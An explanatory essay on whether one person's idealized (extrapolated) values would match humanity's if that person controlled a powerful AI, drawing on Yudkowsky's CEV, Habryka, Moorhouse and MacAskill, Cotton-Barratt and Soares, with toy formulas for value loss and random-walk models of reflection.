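# Whether one person's idealized values would match humanity's

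## What it means to idealize a person's values and compare them with humanity's

A person's idealized values are what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected in ways they endorse. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be mistaken about what to want, even if no moral truths exist independently of what people want. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea in the early 2000s because a machine far more capable than its makers would need some aim. The wishes people voice are often ignorant, inconsistent or cruel, so what they would want on reflection seemed a better aim.

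Most of that writing concerns humanity as a whole. In a narrower case, a very powerful AI works out the idealized values of one person, the controller, and puts them into effect for everyone. How hard people should fight over who the controller is depends on how much controllers would differ after reflection. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, objects to those who would rather see America race ahead than slow down and risk an AI that serves Xi Jinping's values. He would like his own values to win, but he thinks it much better that someone's values win than that no one's do. On the most optimistic version of this view, even a global dictator might reflect, discover what makes a future good and bring it about. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against relying on that, though they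 were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed it.

### From what someone asks for to what they would want

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a website about AI alignment, starts with a friend who asks you for orange juice. You have none, but you do have lemonade, so you bring that, guessing that your friend would have asked for it if they had known what was in your refrigerator. You have slightly idealized your friend's wishes by considering what they would want if they knew one more fact.

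The juice example also illustrates the other steps. With better reasoning, a friend who wants juice for a headache would realize after ten minutes' thought that they have drunk nothing all day and need water. Self-knowledge matters if your friend would rather have had a beer but asked for juice to impress another guest, and would drop the request if they saw that motive plainly. Endorsed self-change applies if your friend craves sugar and wishes they didn't. The idealized friend then lacks the craving, provided that your friend would approve of losing it.

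If a friend asks for orange juice because they want something cold and sweet, bringing lemonade instead is easy to defend, because only the means changed. Philosophers call things we want only as a means instrumental values, and things we want for their own sake terminal values. New facts correct instrumental values fairly mechanically. Terminal values are harder to correct, and idealization usually has to deal with them too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes eight people whose attitudes seem to be in error, and finds that only one of them, a man devoted to a "puppy" that is really an unconscious robot, has made a straightforward mistake about means. The others include a woman who would abandon a cause if she saw that she had joined it to impress a friend, and another who takes sadistic pleasure in imagining a co-worker's failure but wishes she didn't. Idealizing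 these people's values requires a way to decide which of their attitudes should override which others.

A paperclip-making robot might have its goal written down in one place, but Carlsmith points out that humans don't. Idealization therefore uncovers a person's values but also partly determines them, so the definition needs the word "endorse" to rule out changes caused by brainwashing or blows to the head, which nobody thinks reveal what the victim really wanted. The order in which a person reflects could also affect which values they end up with.

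When comparing two people's values, it matters a great deal which ones are terminal, because learning the facts should settle a disagreement about means but may not settle one about ends. The two kinds of disagreement are often hard to tell apart from outside. A reply to Habryka, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), describes a hypothetical in which Hitler learns enough economics and sociology to see that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them. In the discussion of that example, one participant thought his hatred followed from false beliefs and would disappear once they were corrected. Another thought it might survive because feeling superior to someone is enjoyable in itself.

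These ideas predate their use in AI. Arbital lists two close relatives, John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's "reflective equilibrium" and the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. In ideal advisor theories, a fully informed version of a person determines what is good for that person.

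### Yudkowsky's proposal

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do if engineers could give it any aim they liked. He proposed that the AI first work out what each living human would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He called this a person's extrapolated volition, meaning their idealized values. The AI would then act on what those volitions agree about.

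His example of extrapolation is Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self. An AI serving Fred's volition would therefore not help him kill Steve.

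Agreement in the second part, which Yudkowsky calls coherence, depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them. A weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Blocking an outcome should take less agreement than steering the world into one specific future. People can also remain different from one another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, supposes that nearly all extrapolated humans want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

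Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how far anyone should trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can compute will narrow that down, your volition about bananas has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, and would complain if you didn't.
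- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance your present self would find the answer simply incomprehensible.

He wanted distance and spread to weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against doing it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If spread and muddle become too large, the AI should stop rather than guess.

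Yudkowsky favors extrapolating the values of all humanity rather than just the programmers', mostly because this is fairer and avoids giving people a motive to fight. Programmers have no special claim to a larger vote. If a man called Dennis thinks it fair that he should own the world, other people have no reason to go along with him, and advice about whose values to use shouldn't favor the person giving it. Yudkowsky asks what he would tell al-Qaeda programmers who were building a machine to extrapolate values and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would tell them to extrapolate all of humanity, so he feels bound to do the same. Arbital adds that people are most likely to agree on including everyone, because before anyone has computed an answer, Alice has little to say to persuade Carol and Dennis to extrapolate her rather than Bob.

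These reasons for including people apply whether or not their values would come out different, and Yudkowsky never promised that everyone's would come out the same or even decent. He called it a real possibility that, once extrapolated, only 20% of people would care about kindness and the rest would let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The proposal doesn't rule this out. Arbital suggests a partial remedy, a single yes-or-no vote on the result based on the extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project.

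People now often speak of one person's "CEV", as Habryka does in his title. But a single person has an extrapolated volition, and "coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's volitions. The loose usage is harmless as shorthand, but it can make one person's idealized values seem more credible by associating them with a scheme built for billions. In Yudkowsky's scheme, Israelis' hatred of Palestinians and Palestinians' hatred of Israelis cancel out, while the goodwill of people who love everyone adds up. With one controller, there is no opposing hatred to cancel the controller's own. Other people may still influence the controller's reflection, but their own volitions and objections are not counted.

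### How much would everyone else lose?

People arguing about controllers tend to conflate three claims. The strongest is that the controller's idealized values would be the same as everyone's. A weaker claim is that they would be close enough for other people to lose little. The weakest is only that a future based on them would be better than an empty universe, or a universe run by an AI with values alien to any human.

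Habryka defends the weakest of these claims. He allows that humans may "radically diverge" as they reflect, and he says that extrapolating Putin's values would not be as good for him as extrapolating his own. So his estimate that nearly all humans would create a world of flourishing beings isn't evidence that they would create the same world.

A single number helps to keep the claims apart. Let A be the controller and B someone else, and let U_B be how good an outcome is by B's idealized values. The share of value that B retains under A is

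R = [U_B(A's choice) − U_B(empty future)] / [U_B(B's choice) − U_B(empty future)]

The numerator of R is how much better A's future is than an empty universe, as B would judge it on reflection. The denominator is how much better than an empty universe B could have done with the same AI. If A and B have identical values, R is 1. If B would lose little under A's future, R is close to 1. An R above zero means only that B would judge A's future better than an empty universe.

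Gambles can give meaning to numbers for the worth of whole futures. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, counts the best achievable future as more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. If we treat extinction as the empty future, R = 0.3 means that B would be indifferent between getting A's future for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the future B would choose and a 70% chance of extinction.

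Some invented figures show the range. Score the empty future at 0 for B, and B's own choice at 100.

Suppose A and B both want vast numbers of free and happy people, and A also wants a few solar systems set aside for monuments to herself. B thinks the monuments are a waste and scores A's future at 97, so R = 0.97.

Suppose A cares only about pleasure, while B cares about friendship, knowledge and achievement. Today they would agree on most things, because good health and freedom from poverty serve both sets of ends. A powerful AI lets each of them go beyond these shared means and build what they want for its own sake. A fills the universe with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. B sees almost nothing of value there and scores it at 2, which makes R = 0.02, even though neither of them is cruel or misinformed.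 A disagreement about scale alone could cause a similar loss. If the value B sees in a future grows with the number of flourishing lives, and A is content with one well-run solar system, B could lose nearly all the value that a galaxy might have held.

For a negative case, suppose A creates a civilization that B would score at 60, along with a large permanent class of people whose suffering B scores at −100. The total is −40, so R = −0.4 and B would prefer the empty universe. B would accept a gamble between B's own choice and A's future over the empty universe only if the chance of B's own choice were at least two in seven.

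R can't exceed 1, because B's choice is by definition the best B could get, but it can fall far below −1. R can also change when A and B swap roles. If B is easygoing and A is fussy, B may retain nearly all the value when A chooses, while A would retain very little when B chooses. R is undefined for someone who concludes on reflection that an empty universe is best, because the denominator is then zero.

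The size of R, and not just its sign, matters in a race between rival AI projects. Suppose B's side can either accept A as controller or race, with some chance of getting B's own choice and extinction otherwise. Racing is better for B only if the chance of success is greater than R. If R is 0.97, even a 5% risk of extinction is too much, but if R is 0.02, B should accept a 90% risk. This comparison leaves out a lot, including the chance that A wins the race anyway, and many people will object to gambling with extinction on such terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that their way of measuring value has consequences that don't seem intuitively obvious. Still, the comparison shows that a future "better than nothing" may be far worse for B than B's own choice, and that Habryka's advice to worry much less about bad people in charge than about a valueless future is sound only if R is well above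 zero.

Comparing a controller with an AI that has alien values also requires B's score for the future the AI would produce, which needn't be zero. If the AI leaves the universe full of machinery but without minds, the score is close to zero, and any controller with a positive R does better. If the AI creates minds that suffer, even a controller with a negative R might be less bad.

### Whose values are humanity's?

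The formula compares A with one other person, B. Replacing B with humanity assumes that humanity has idealized values, which it may not. Yudkowsky accepted that the extrapolation might find nothing that humanity could be said to want. The answer on Arbital is that an AI should leave alone the matters people don't agree on, and that if they seem to agree on nothing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating them. That rule is sensible for an AI, but it doesn't provide a score for the many futures extrapolated people would disagree about.

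Adding up everyone's scores requires choosing how to weight them. A reader commenting on the Arbital page lists several candidates: equal weight for each living person, weight in proportion to present influence, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or a share for the people who would have lived in later generations. The reader doubts that any of these is obvious enough for everyone to accept without argument. Comparing the controller with people one at a time avoids the choice, but it gives a spread of answers instead of a single figure. A controller could have an R of 0.95 for those who share her religion and 0.05 for those who don't, and whether that makes her values close to humanity's depends on whom one counts and how.

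## The case that reflection brings nearly everyone to the same place

If everyone's idealized values were the same, it wouldn't matter whom we counted as humanity or which person became the controller. R would be close to 1 for any two people. People could still differ in their tastes, but they would need to agree about how most of the universe's resources should be used.

People who expect reflection to bring nearly everyone to the same values argue that humans have nearly the same brains, that many moral disagreements come from mistakes, that conflicting wishes may serve a common purpose, and that wise people learn from one another. Someone could reject any one of these reasons and still accept the rest.

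### Nearly identical brains

Yudkowsky makes the biological argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A complex adaptation such as a wing depends on many genes working together. Suppose gene B helps only animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, B is seldom useful, so natural selection does little to spread it until A is nearly universal. If an adaptation needs six genes, each present in 10% of the population, an animal has all six with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and its offspring will probably not inherit the full set. Yudkowsky concludes that all members of a sexually reproducing species have the same complex adaptations, though they may differ in small ways, such as how smooth a bird's feathers are.

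The same should be true of brains. People in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Yudkowsky writes that we must all be "very nearly clones". If our values come from this shared machinery, people who reflect on the same facts should end up with similar values. In 1990, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had already tried to reconcile a universal human nature with the genetic uniqueness of individuals in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, which traces both to evolution.

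But people can share the same psychological traits and have them to different degrees. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but some people feel a great deal of it and others hardly any. How much these differences matter depends on what else a person wants. A controller with only a little pity for strangers might still give them most of the galaxies if she has no other use for the galaxies, but she may give them nothing if she does.

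Species can also sustain lasting variation. Some traits are most advantageous when they are rare, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Such a trait spreads until it is common enough to lose its advantage, so neither the trait nor its alternative dies out. The numbers of males and females stay roughly balanced for this reason, since members of the scarcer sex can expect more offspring. Yudkowsky treats sex as the single exception to his rule, but readers of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* replied that frequency-dependent selection is much more widespread and might sustain rare personality types. A commenter on Habryka's *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* suggests psychopathy as a candidate. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay disputed the claim that A must become nearly universal before selection can favor B. If a fifth of the population has A, and B does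 no harm to the rest, selection favors B a fifth as strongly as it would if everyone had A, which may be enough for B to spread.

Culture leaves a larger gap in the argument. When a reader asked whether the rule also applied to ideas, Yudkowsky replied that it didn't, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. So the biological argument doesn't cover values people learn from their parents, religion or country. He also denied that he was preparing to argue for a more or less objective human morality.

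Yudkowsky may since have changed his mind about psychological unity. A commenter on Habryka's essay writes that Yudkowsky "seemingly disavows it now", and points to the differences between people's values in *Planecrash*, a long work of fiction Yudkowsky co-wrote. The guess in another comment is that he now expects some people to prefer an empty universe on reflection, because they hate suffering so much more than they like flourishing. This is weak evidence, since neither comment quotes him. However, he never promised convergence, even in 2004.

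### Moral disagreement as error

People with different upbringings might still agree if they stopped making mistakes. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and Sally, who disagrees. Yudkowsky argues that Bob can be mistaken even about his own morality, because a person's morality is like a short computer program that takes a very long time to run. Bob hasn't seen the final output, so his guess about it could be wrong.

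Bob might have gone wrong in several ways. He might falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He might be confused about consciousness and so have adopted a bad rule about what counts as a person, in which case clearing up the confusion would change what he says he values for its own sake. His Christian upbringing might still influence his judgment although he no longer thinks it should. Or he might believe that God's word settles moral questions, and if that is a mistake, correcting it would change many of his moral beliefs at once.

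Sally expects that most people would agree with her if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments, and Bob expects the same of his own view. If they share a moral standard, at least one of them is wrong about what it implies. Yudkowsky doesn't prove that they share one. Sally assumes that they do "until proven otherwise", and Bob admits that they might differ in ways no argument could resolve. Yudkowsky considers this an extreme conclusion to draw about a fellow human, and wouldn't draw it even about a psychopath who would choose to be cured if fully informed.

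Some of Yudkowsky's readers found it less extreme than he did. One avoided steak because cows may feel pain and fear death, and asked another reader whether any discovery about cows' brains could bring them into agreement. The other accepted that cows do both and still thought eating steak was a good idea. More reflection might have changed that reader's mind, but their disagreement didn't come from a mistake about cows. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky would tell gay people that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. If they wouldn't, people can know everything relevant about an unusual trait and still want to keep it.

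The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose criticism prompted Yudkowsky's essay, thinks that the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. On his view, Bob can be mistaken even if no argument could persuade him. This allows for a single right answer, but a stubborn person might never reach it through reflection. If Bob's idealized values are whatever he would believe after hearing all the facts and arguments, they may reflect his bad logic.

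Michael Smith gave this idea its best-known defense in *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to Smith, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making their desires fit together. Smith thinks that people who argue about what there is reason to do are arguing about the same subject. So if such reasons exist, all fully rational people must want the same things in the same circumstances. His view allows for differences in taste, because your liking for beer is part of your circumstances, and a fully rational wine drinker could still want you to have beer. Smith is also encouraged that argument has helped settle some entrenched disputes, including the one over slavery.

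David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had given no good reason to expect this agreement. Making one person's desires fit together needn't make them fit with anyone else's. A person who wants only pleasure in the world and a person who wants knowledge and achievement could each have coherent desires. Smith's point about the meaning of "reason" doesn't help predict what fully rational people would want. If the word presupposes that they would agree, and they wouldn't, then there are no reasons of the kind Smith describes, a consequence Smith accepts.

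### A common purpose behind conflicting wishes

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, suggests that people whose wishes clash may want the same thing at a more general level. Suppose one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that its existence offends her, while another feels the reverse. Their perfect worlds are incompatible, but both want food they find tasty. Ruthenis hypothesizes that if people kept restating their values in more general terms, most would arrive at a single goal, such as human flourishing.

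A counting argument gives this some support. General descriptions of the world have fewer parts than detailed ones, and each part can be in fewer states. There are fewer countries than people, for example, and you have far fewer possible moods than there are ways to arrange the atoms in your brain. When many detailed preferences have to fit into a smaller number of general ones, some that used to conflict will coincide.

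One rough way to translate a detailed preference into a general one is to take an average. If U(x) is how much someone values a detailed state of the world x, and y is a general description that covers many such states, then the value of y is

V(y) = Σ P(x | y) × U(x)

where P(x | y) is the probability of x given y, and the sum runs over all the detailed states.

Averaging can hide a disagreement. Suppose "plenty to eat" covers two equally likely worlds, one with only pizza and one with only seafood. The pizza lover scores them 10 and 0, the seafood lover scores them 0 and 10, and both score an empty universe at 0. Each then scores "plenty to eat" at 5, so they agree perfectly in general terms. But an AI has to create a particular world. If the pizza lover is the controller and chooses her favorite, the seafood lover gets 0 out of a possible 10, and R = 0.

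An AI could serve both dishes and keep each person away from the one they hate, and Ruthenis thinks both would then be happy enough. But each would still dislike that the other dish exists. This is a compromise between people who want different things, and a controller doesn't need to compromise.

If any general description were allowed, agreement would be trivial. Everyone wants the world to be "good", but they may disagree completely about which worlds are good. Ruthenis answers that the useful general descriptions are facts about how a system behaves. Someone tracking a huge number of particles might notice that they form two bodies in orbit around each other, and this would be true whatever the observer cared about. "Good" isn't a description of that kind, so the hypothesis needs "flourishing" to be more like "two bodies in orbit" than like "good". Moorhouse and MacAskill's happiness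 machines make this doubtful, because people who care only about pleasure would say the machines flourish, while people who care about autonomy would say they don't.

Two people can also care about the same thing in opposite directions, and Ruthenis accepts that true sadists want the reverse of what most people want. People's preferences about how to generalize their values are another difficulty. Someone who feels a thrill at the thought of stealing usually wants to be rid of the feeling, not to find a harmless outlet for it. Ruthenis worries that accounting for such preferences may require simulating the person's entire mind. The hypothesis also doesn't seem to make Ruthenis optimistic about one person controlling a powerful AI. In the discussion of Habryka's essay, Ruthenis rates Putin getting one as worse than extinction.

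### Deferring to other people

People could also keep different moral intuitions but act alike, if each of them gave their own intuitions little weight. In a future where everyone reasons extremely well and knows that everyone else does too, someone might take the fact that most people disagree with her as a sign that she is wrong, for example about whether it is good to create extra happy people. Everyone might then follow the latest survey of everyone's opinions. If each person gives weight w to their own intuition and 1 − w to the average, the gap between any two people's views shrinks to w times its original size, so with w = 0.01, a hundredth of the disagreement remains.

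Deference makes sense when other people are more likely to be right. For a thirty-year space voyage, you would do better to let an excellent nutritionist choose the food than to guess, because there are facts about which foods will keep you healthy. But if no moral truths exist independently of what people want, it's unclear what other people could be right about when they disagree with you about ends. Their views might be evidence of where your own reflection would lead, but only if their minds work like yours, in which case you would eventually have agreed anyway. Moral realists have a better reason to defer, provided they think other people's intuitions track the moral truth.

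Surveys also don't help with selfish wishes. A man who wants his own descendants to own the galaxy won't think he has made a mistake when he learns that everyone else wants the same for theirs. A controller's AI could tell her what everyone else would think on reflection, but she would still have to want to go along with it.

### How likely is convergence?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who writes about humanity's long-term future, gives a probability of about 75% to a broad version of the claim, which he calls the "convergent morality thesis." The thesis is that the idealized values of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would approximately coincide. His estimate was 60% in a draft two years earlier, and he says the current figure isn't robust. The thesis is a prediction about minds, so it doesn't require moral realism.

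Much of Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from the experience of reflecting. People reach conclusions by arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. He expects to move toward the views of smart people who have thought hard about a question more often than they move toward his. If he were giving someone control of the universe, he would care more about whether they would make a serious effort to work out what was right than about their present moral views. His intuitions are stronger about morality than about art, and stronger about people from similar cultures than about people from distant ones. The difference between cultures suggests that some of the apparent convergence may be conformity, since people who have read the same books and admire the same thinkers will tend to find the same arguments persuasive.

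Agreement may also be confined to means. Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that values paperclips for their own sake and another that values staples. Both would probably forbid theft, because it would slow production. But if each had a very powerful AI, one would fill the universe with paperclips and the other with staples.

Human morality might be like this if its rules only served the goal of producing more humans. Cotton-Barratt thinks this goal shaped many of our moral intuitions but that people are leaving it behind as they reflect. If they are, he sees three possibilities.

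| Where reflection leads | His probability | What it means for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Each person ends up with significantly different values | 40% | The agreement we see now is temporary |
| Many humans agree, but for reasons peculiar to humans | 15% | Many people would share a controller's values if she reflected as they did |
| Many humans agree on something more universal | 45% | The same, and some aliens would agree too |

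The last two rows add up to a 60% chance that many humans converge. But by "many humans" Cotton-Barratt means, for example, those who are trying to be moral and reflective. A controller might not be one of them, so the chance that a given controller would agree with nearly everyone must be below 60%. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much more doubtful about convergence in general.

Cotton-Barratt gives the middle possibility only 15% because it requires human minds to be unusually close to one another. Yudkowsky's biological argument implies that they are, so anyone who expects convergence mainly because humans have nearly the same brains should give the middle possibility much more than 15%.

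His 75% also includes agreement through acausal trade, in which minds that can't communicate help one another because each predicts that the others will do the same. Minds that trade this way still want different things. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that trading is cleanly distinct from sharing values, since learning what other minds want might change what someone wants on reflection. But to the extent that the 75% depends on trade, it overstates the chance that a controller would want what everyone else wants.

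He also argues that the first possibility should count for less when we decide what to do. If people's idealized values differ that much, he thinks his own would probably differ between today and tomorrow, so he has little reason to prefer them to those of another reasonable person. This argument works only if people's idealized values depend little on where they started. If people kept some of their culture or selfishness after reflection, your idealized values would be much closer to what you want now than a stranger's, and you would have good reason to care who the controller was.

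### Would one caring person be enough?

Even if people's idealized values differed, a controller who cared about others might give them what they wanted. In early discussions of Yudkowsky's proposal, some people argued that an AI didn't need to extrapolate the values of all humanity. The programmers care about everyone else, they said, and extrapolation would preserve that concern if it worked at all, so an AI that served only the programmers would look after everyone.

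Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, applies this reasoning to himself. He guesses that an AI would get the same result from extrapolating his values as from extrapolating humanity's, or nearly the same, perhaps because his idealized self would decide to act on humanity's values. If he is right, R would be close to 1 for nearly everyone, even if his own tastes remained unusual. He thinks the developers of a very powerful AI should try to make the future great "on its own terms", without locking in the moral opinions of any company, government or nation, or of humanity today. If they do this properly, he expects it won't matter who they are, because careful reflection from many starting points leads to the same place.

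Soares illustrates the danger of lock-in by imagining that the ancient Romans had fixed their morals forever. Most people today would agree that this would have been a disaster. But the example is poor evidence that reflection makes people's values converge, because even if moral views drifted at random, people in every era would find that past views had gradually come to resemble their own. Developers would also have to choose how people reflect, and that choice would depend on what the developers already valued.

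The size of the universe makes Soares's view more plausible. Many idiosyncratic wishes concern a person's own life, and there is room for a very large number of different lives. A controller who prefers vanilla has no reason to stop anyone else from eating chocolate. Wishes about how everyone should live, or about what to do with unused galaxies, are harder to accommodate.

Soares's guess also depends on his already valuing fairness and humanity's ability to choose its own future. This is some evidence about Soares, but little about a controller who cares only about her family or nation. It isn't conclusive even for Soares, because he wouldn't need to reflect if he could reliably foresee what he would want afterward.

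Some supporters of extrapolating only a small, trusted team have also said that this would be safer than extrapolating everyone, because humanity's idealized values might include something repugnant. But the team's idealized values could be safer only if they differed from humanity's and the team would overrule some people. Those people would then have less say than in a scheme that included everyone. Another critic asked people who expect the rest of humanity to eventually agree with them how many of their own most important values they expect reflection to overturn. Someone who expects to give up none of them is probably imagining that everyone else will adopt his current views.

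## The case that reflection leaves people apart

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with readers who would trust a dictator to bring about a "mostly-great future", one with more than half the value of the best achievable future. The dictator would have to work out what makes a future good, come to want it, and produce it. A very powerful AI could help a great deal with working out what is good and producing it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would do much to make the dictator want it. They also doubt that different people who reasoned well would all reach the same answer.

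Suppose two women both give money to the poor. One wants to do whatever is best, and would switch to something else if she learned that it did more good. The other wants to help the poor, and would keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers say that the first wants the good *de dicto* and the second wants it *de re*. If an AI worked out what was best, only the first woman would change what she did. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people are more like the second woman, in that they want more of the particular things they like, including their own power. A dictator like this might have little use for even excellent advice on ethics.

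Enormous wealth might make up for weak motives. People's wishes for themselves tend to run out, while the wish to help others can absorb almost any amount of money. If x is what someone spends on herself and y is what she spends on others, a simple way to write her preferences is

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where f rises more and more slowly. Take f(x) = 100 ln x as an example. Once she has spent 100 units on herself, another unit is worth more to her if she gives it away. With 200 units she would give away half. With a million she would give away 99.99%, though she is no kinder than before.

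But y can stand for anything a person never tires of. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want to own ever more galaxies as collector's items, or to see more and more shrines to their own image. Today's billionaires are not very encouraging either. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence, because billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that philanthropy may be 20–50% of what billionaires spend.

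### Why people's present agreement may not last

People's agreement about health, wealth and freedom may be mostly about means, like the agreement between Cotton-Barratt's paperclip and staple societies. Two people might each list the improvements they want in order of priority, both starting with curing the easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty. Since humanity hasn't finished the first few items, they can work together for a long time without learning what is at the bottom of each other's lists. Eventually they may reach an item on one list that rules out something on the other.

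People also agree for reasons unrelated to reflection. Anyone with very unusual moral views risks disapproval and finds it harder to trade or cooperate. The Mormon church defended polygamy until 1890, when, after intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A controller wouldn't need anyone's approval or cooperation, so she might lose whatever part of her morality depends on needing them.

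Liberal values spread over the last few centuries as people became more educated, which looks like better evidence that people's values are converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations. Perhaps liberal values spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialize first and win the major wars. Perhaps they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they may lose their advantage once AI does the work. Or perhaps global trade rewards countries for conforming. It also isn't clear that values are still converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a study, which they say they haven't vetted, in which Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality has grown over the last 40 years.

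Much past progress also came about because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued their case. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of these things. A controller might design digital minds to enjoy serving her, so that they never complain. If that is wrong, she would have to notice it without anyone objecting.

Finally, people have done very little reflecting so far, so the fact that their values are fairly close today is poor evidence that they would be close after the equivalent of millions of years of thought. Two people who set out from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be near each other, whichever directions they take. But if they walk in straight lines for a hundred miles, a difference of one degree will put them 1.7 miles apart.

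### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider walkers who wander at random. In a toy model of this, each person's moral view is a point on a plane, and each step of reflection moves the point one unit in a random direction. The model is only an illustration, not an estimate of how people really reflect.

Suppose two people start at the same point and move independently. Their steps are as likely to bring them together as to take them apart, so on average each pair of steps adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the square of the distance between them. After n steps their typical separation is therefore

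√(2n)

which is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. A hundred times as much reflection makes the gap ten times as large.

If they start a distance g apart instead, their typical separation is √(g² + 2n), so the starting gap soon makes little difference. After 10,000 steps, someone who started 10 units away from you will typically be 142 units away, compared with 141 for an exact copy of you. This version of the model represents people who drift apart at random, and it supports Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that if reflection is that unpredictable, you have little reason to prefer your own idealized values to a stranger's.

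Now leave out the random steps and suppose that good arguments draw everyone toward the same point. If each step closes a fraction θ of the remaining distance, the gap after n steps is

g(1 − θ)^n

With θ = 0.05, less than 1% of the original gap remains after 100 steps. This is what Soares and others who believe in convergence expect. With the random steps added back in, people still converge, but not completely. At the same θ, two people would typically stay about 4.5 units apart however long they reflected.

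In the third version, each person is drawn toward a point of their own, perhaps because of temperament, upbringing or religion. The gap between two people then approaches the distance between their points. It could end up smaller than it is today if reflection clears up some misunderstandings, but more reflection won't close it. This version represents the view that people stay apart because of who they are, and it gives the most reason to care who the controller is.

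The arithmetic leaves out facts about people that determine which version is closest to the truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that reflection is at least partly random. One reason to doubt the purely random version is that people often hear the same arguments and react in similar ways. If two people's steps have a correlation of 0.99, they are typically only 14 units apart after 10,000 steps. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities, and to alter their own minds in very different ways, which would make their steps less alike.

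A controller could also remove most of the randomness. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that each person will be able to run billions of reflection processes, from different starting points and with different methods. If a controller averaged a billion random walks from her present view, the random parts would almost cancel. But if nothing pulled her in any direction, the average would be very close to the view she started with. She wouldn't drift away from other people, but she wouldn't get any closer to them either. To get closer, she and they would need something that pulls them in the same direction.

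### Would moral truth pull people together?

If moral realism is true, there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants or thinks, and everyone who reflects well might find them. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism would make convergence more likely. But they think the truth would probably strike most people as very strange, since there is no reason for it to resemble what people already want. People might then come to agree about what is right without wanting to do it.

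How likely this is depends on how moral beliefs are connected to motives. Internalists think you can't really believe stealing is wrong without being at least somewhat averse to it, and externalists think you can. If externalists are right, a controller could learn the moral truth and remain unmoved, like the many people who think they ought to give more to charity but don't. If internalists are right, she might prefer not to learn it, much as people avoid lectures about charity.

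Reflection also might not lead people to moral truth at all. The philosopher Sharon Street asks moral realists to explain how minds shaped by a messy evolutionary history came to have moral intuitions that match truths independent of those minds. A reader of *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about Street's work, asked whether the same argument would count against mathematics, where evolved minds do seem to discover such truths. That is a fair defense of convergence, but people can accept a theorem without changing what they want. Another reader wrote that if the ideal morality turned out to be counting blades of grass, he would conclude that he and the realist were talking about different things.

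Suppose instead that antirealism is true and the right outcome for you is whatever an idealized version of you would prefer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people would then be more motivated to pursue the good, because it is closer to what they already want, but much less likely to agree about it. They expect less agreement mainly because of what they call free parameters, questions that facts and consistency leave open and that each person could settle in many ways.

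The main example is two people who have both become classical utilitarians and want to maximize happiness minus suffering. This is far more agreement than most people have. But they must still agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences no human has ever had. They must also agree on which sizes and types of brains or other physical systems produce those experiences most efficiently. Derek Parfit pointed out that the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If each utilitarian extends "pleasure" from these examples in a slightly different way, they may end up filling the universe with different things.

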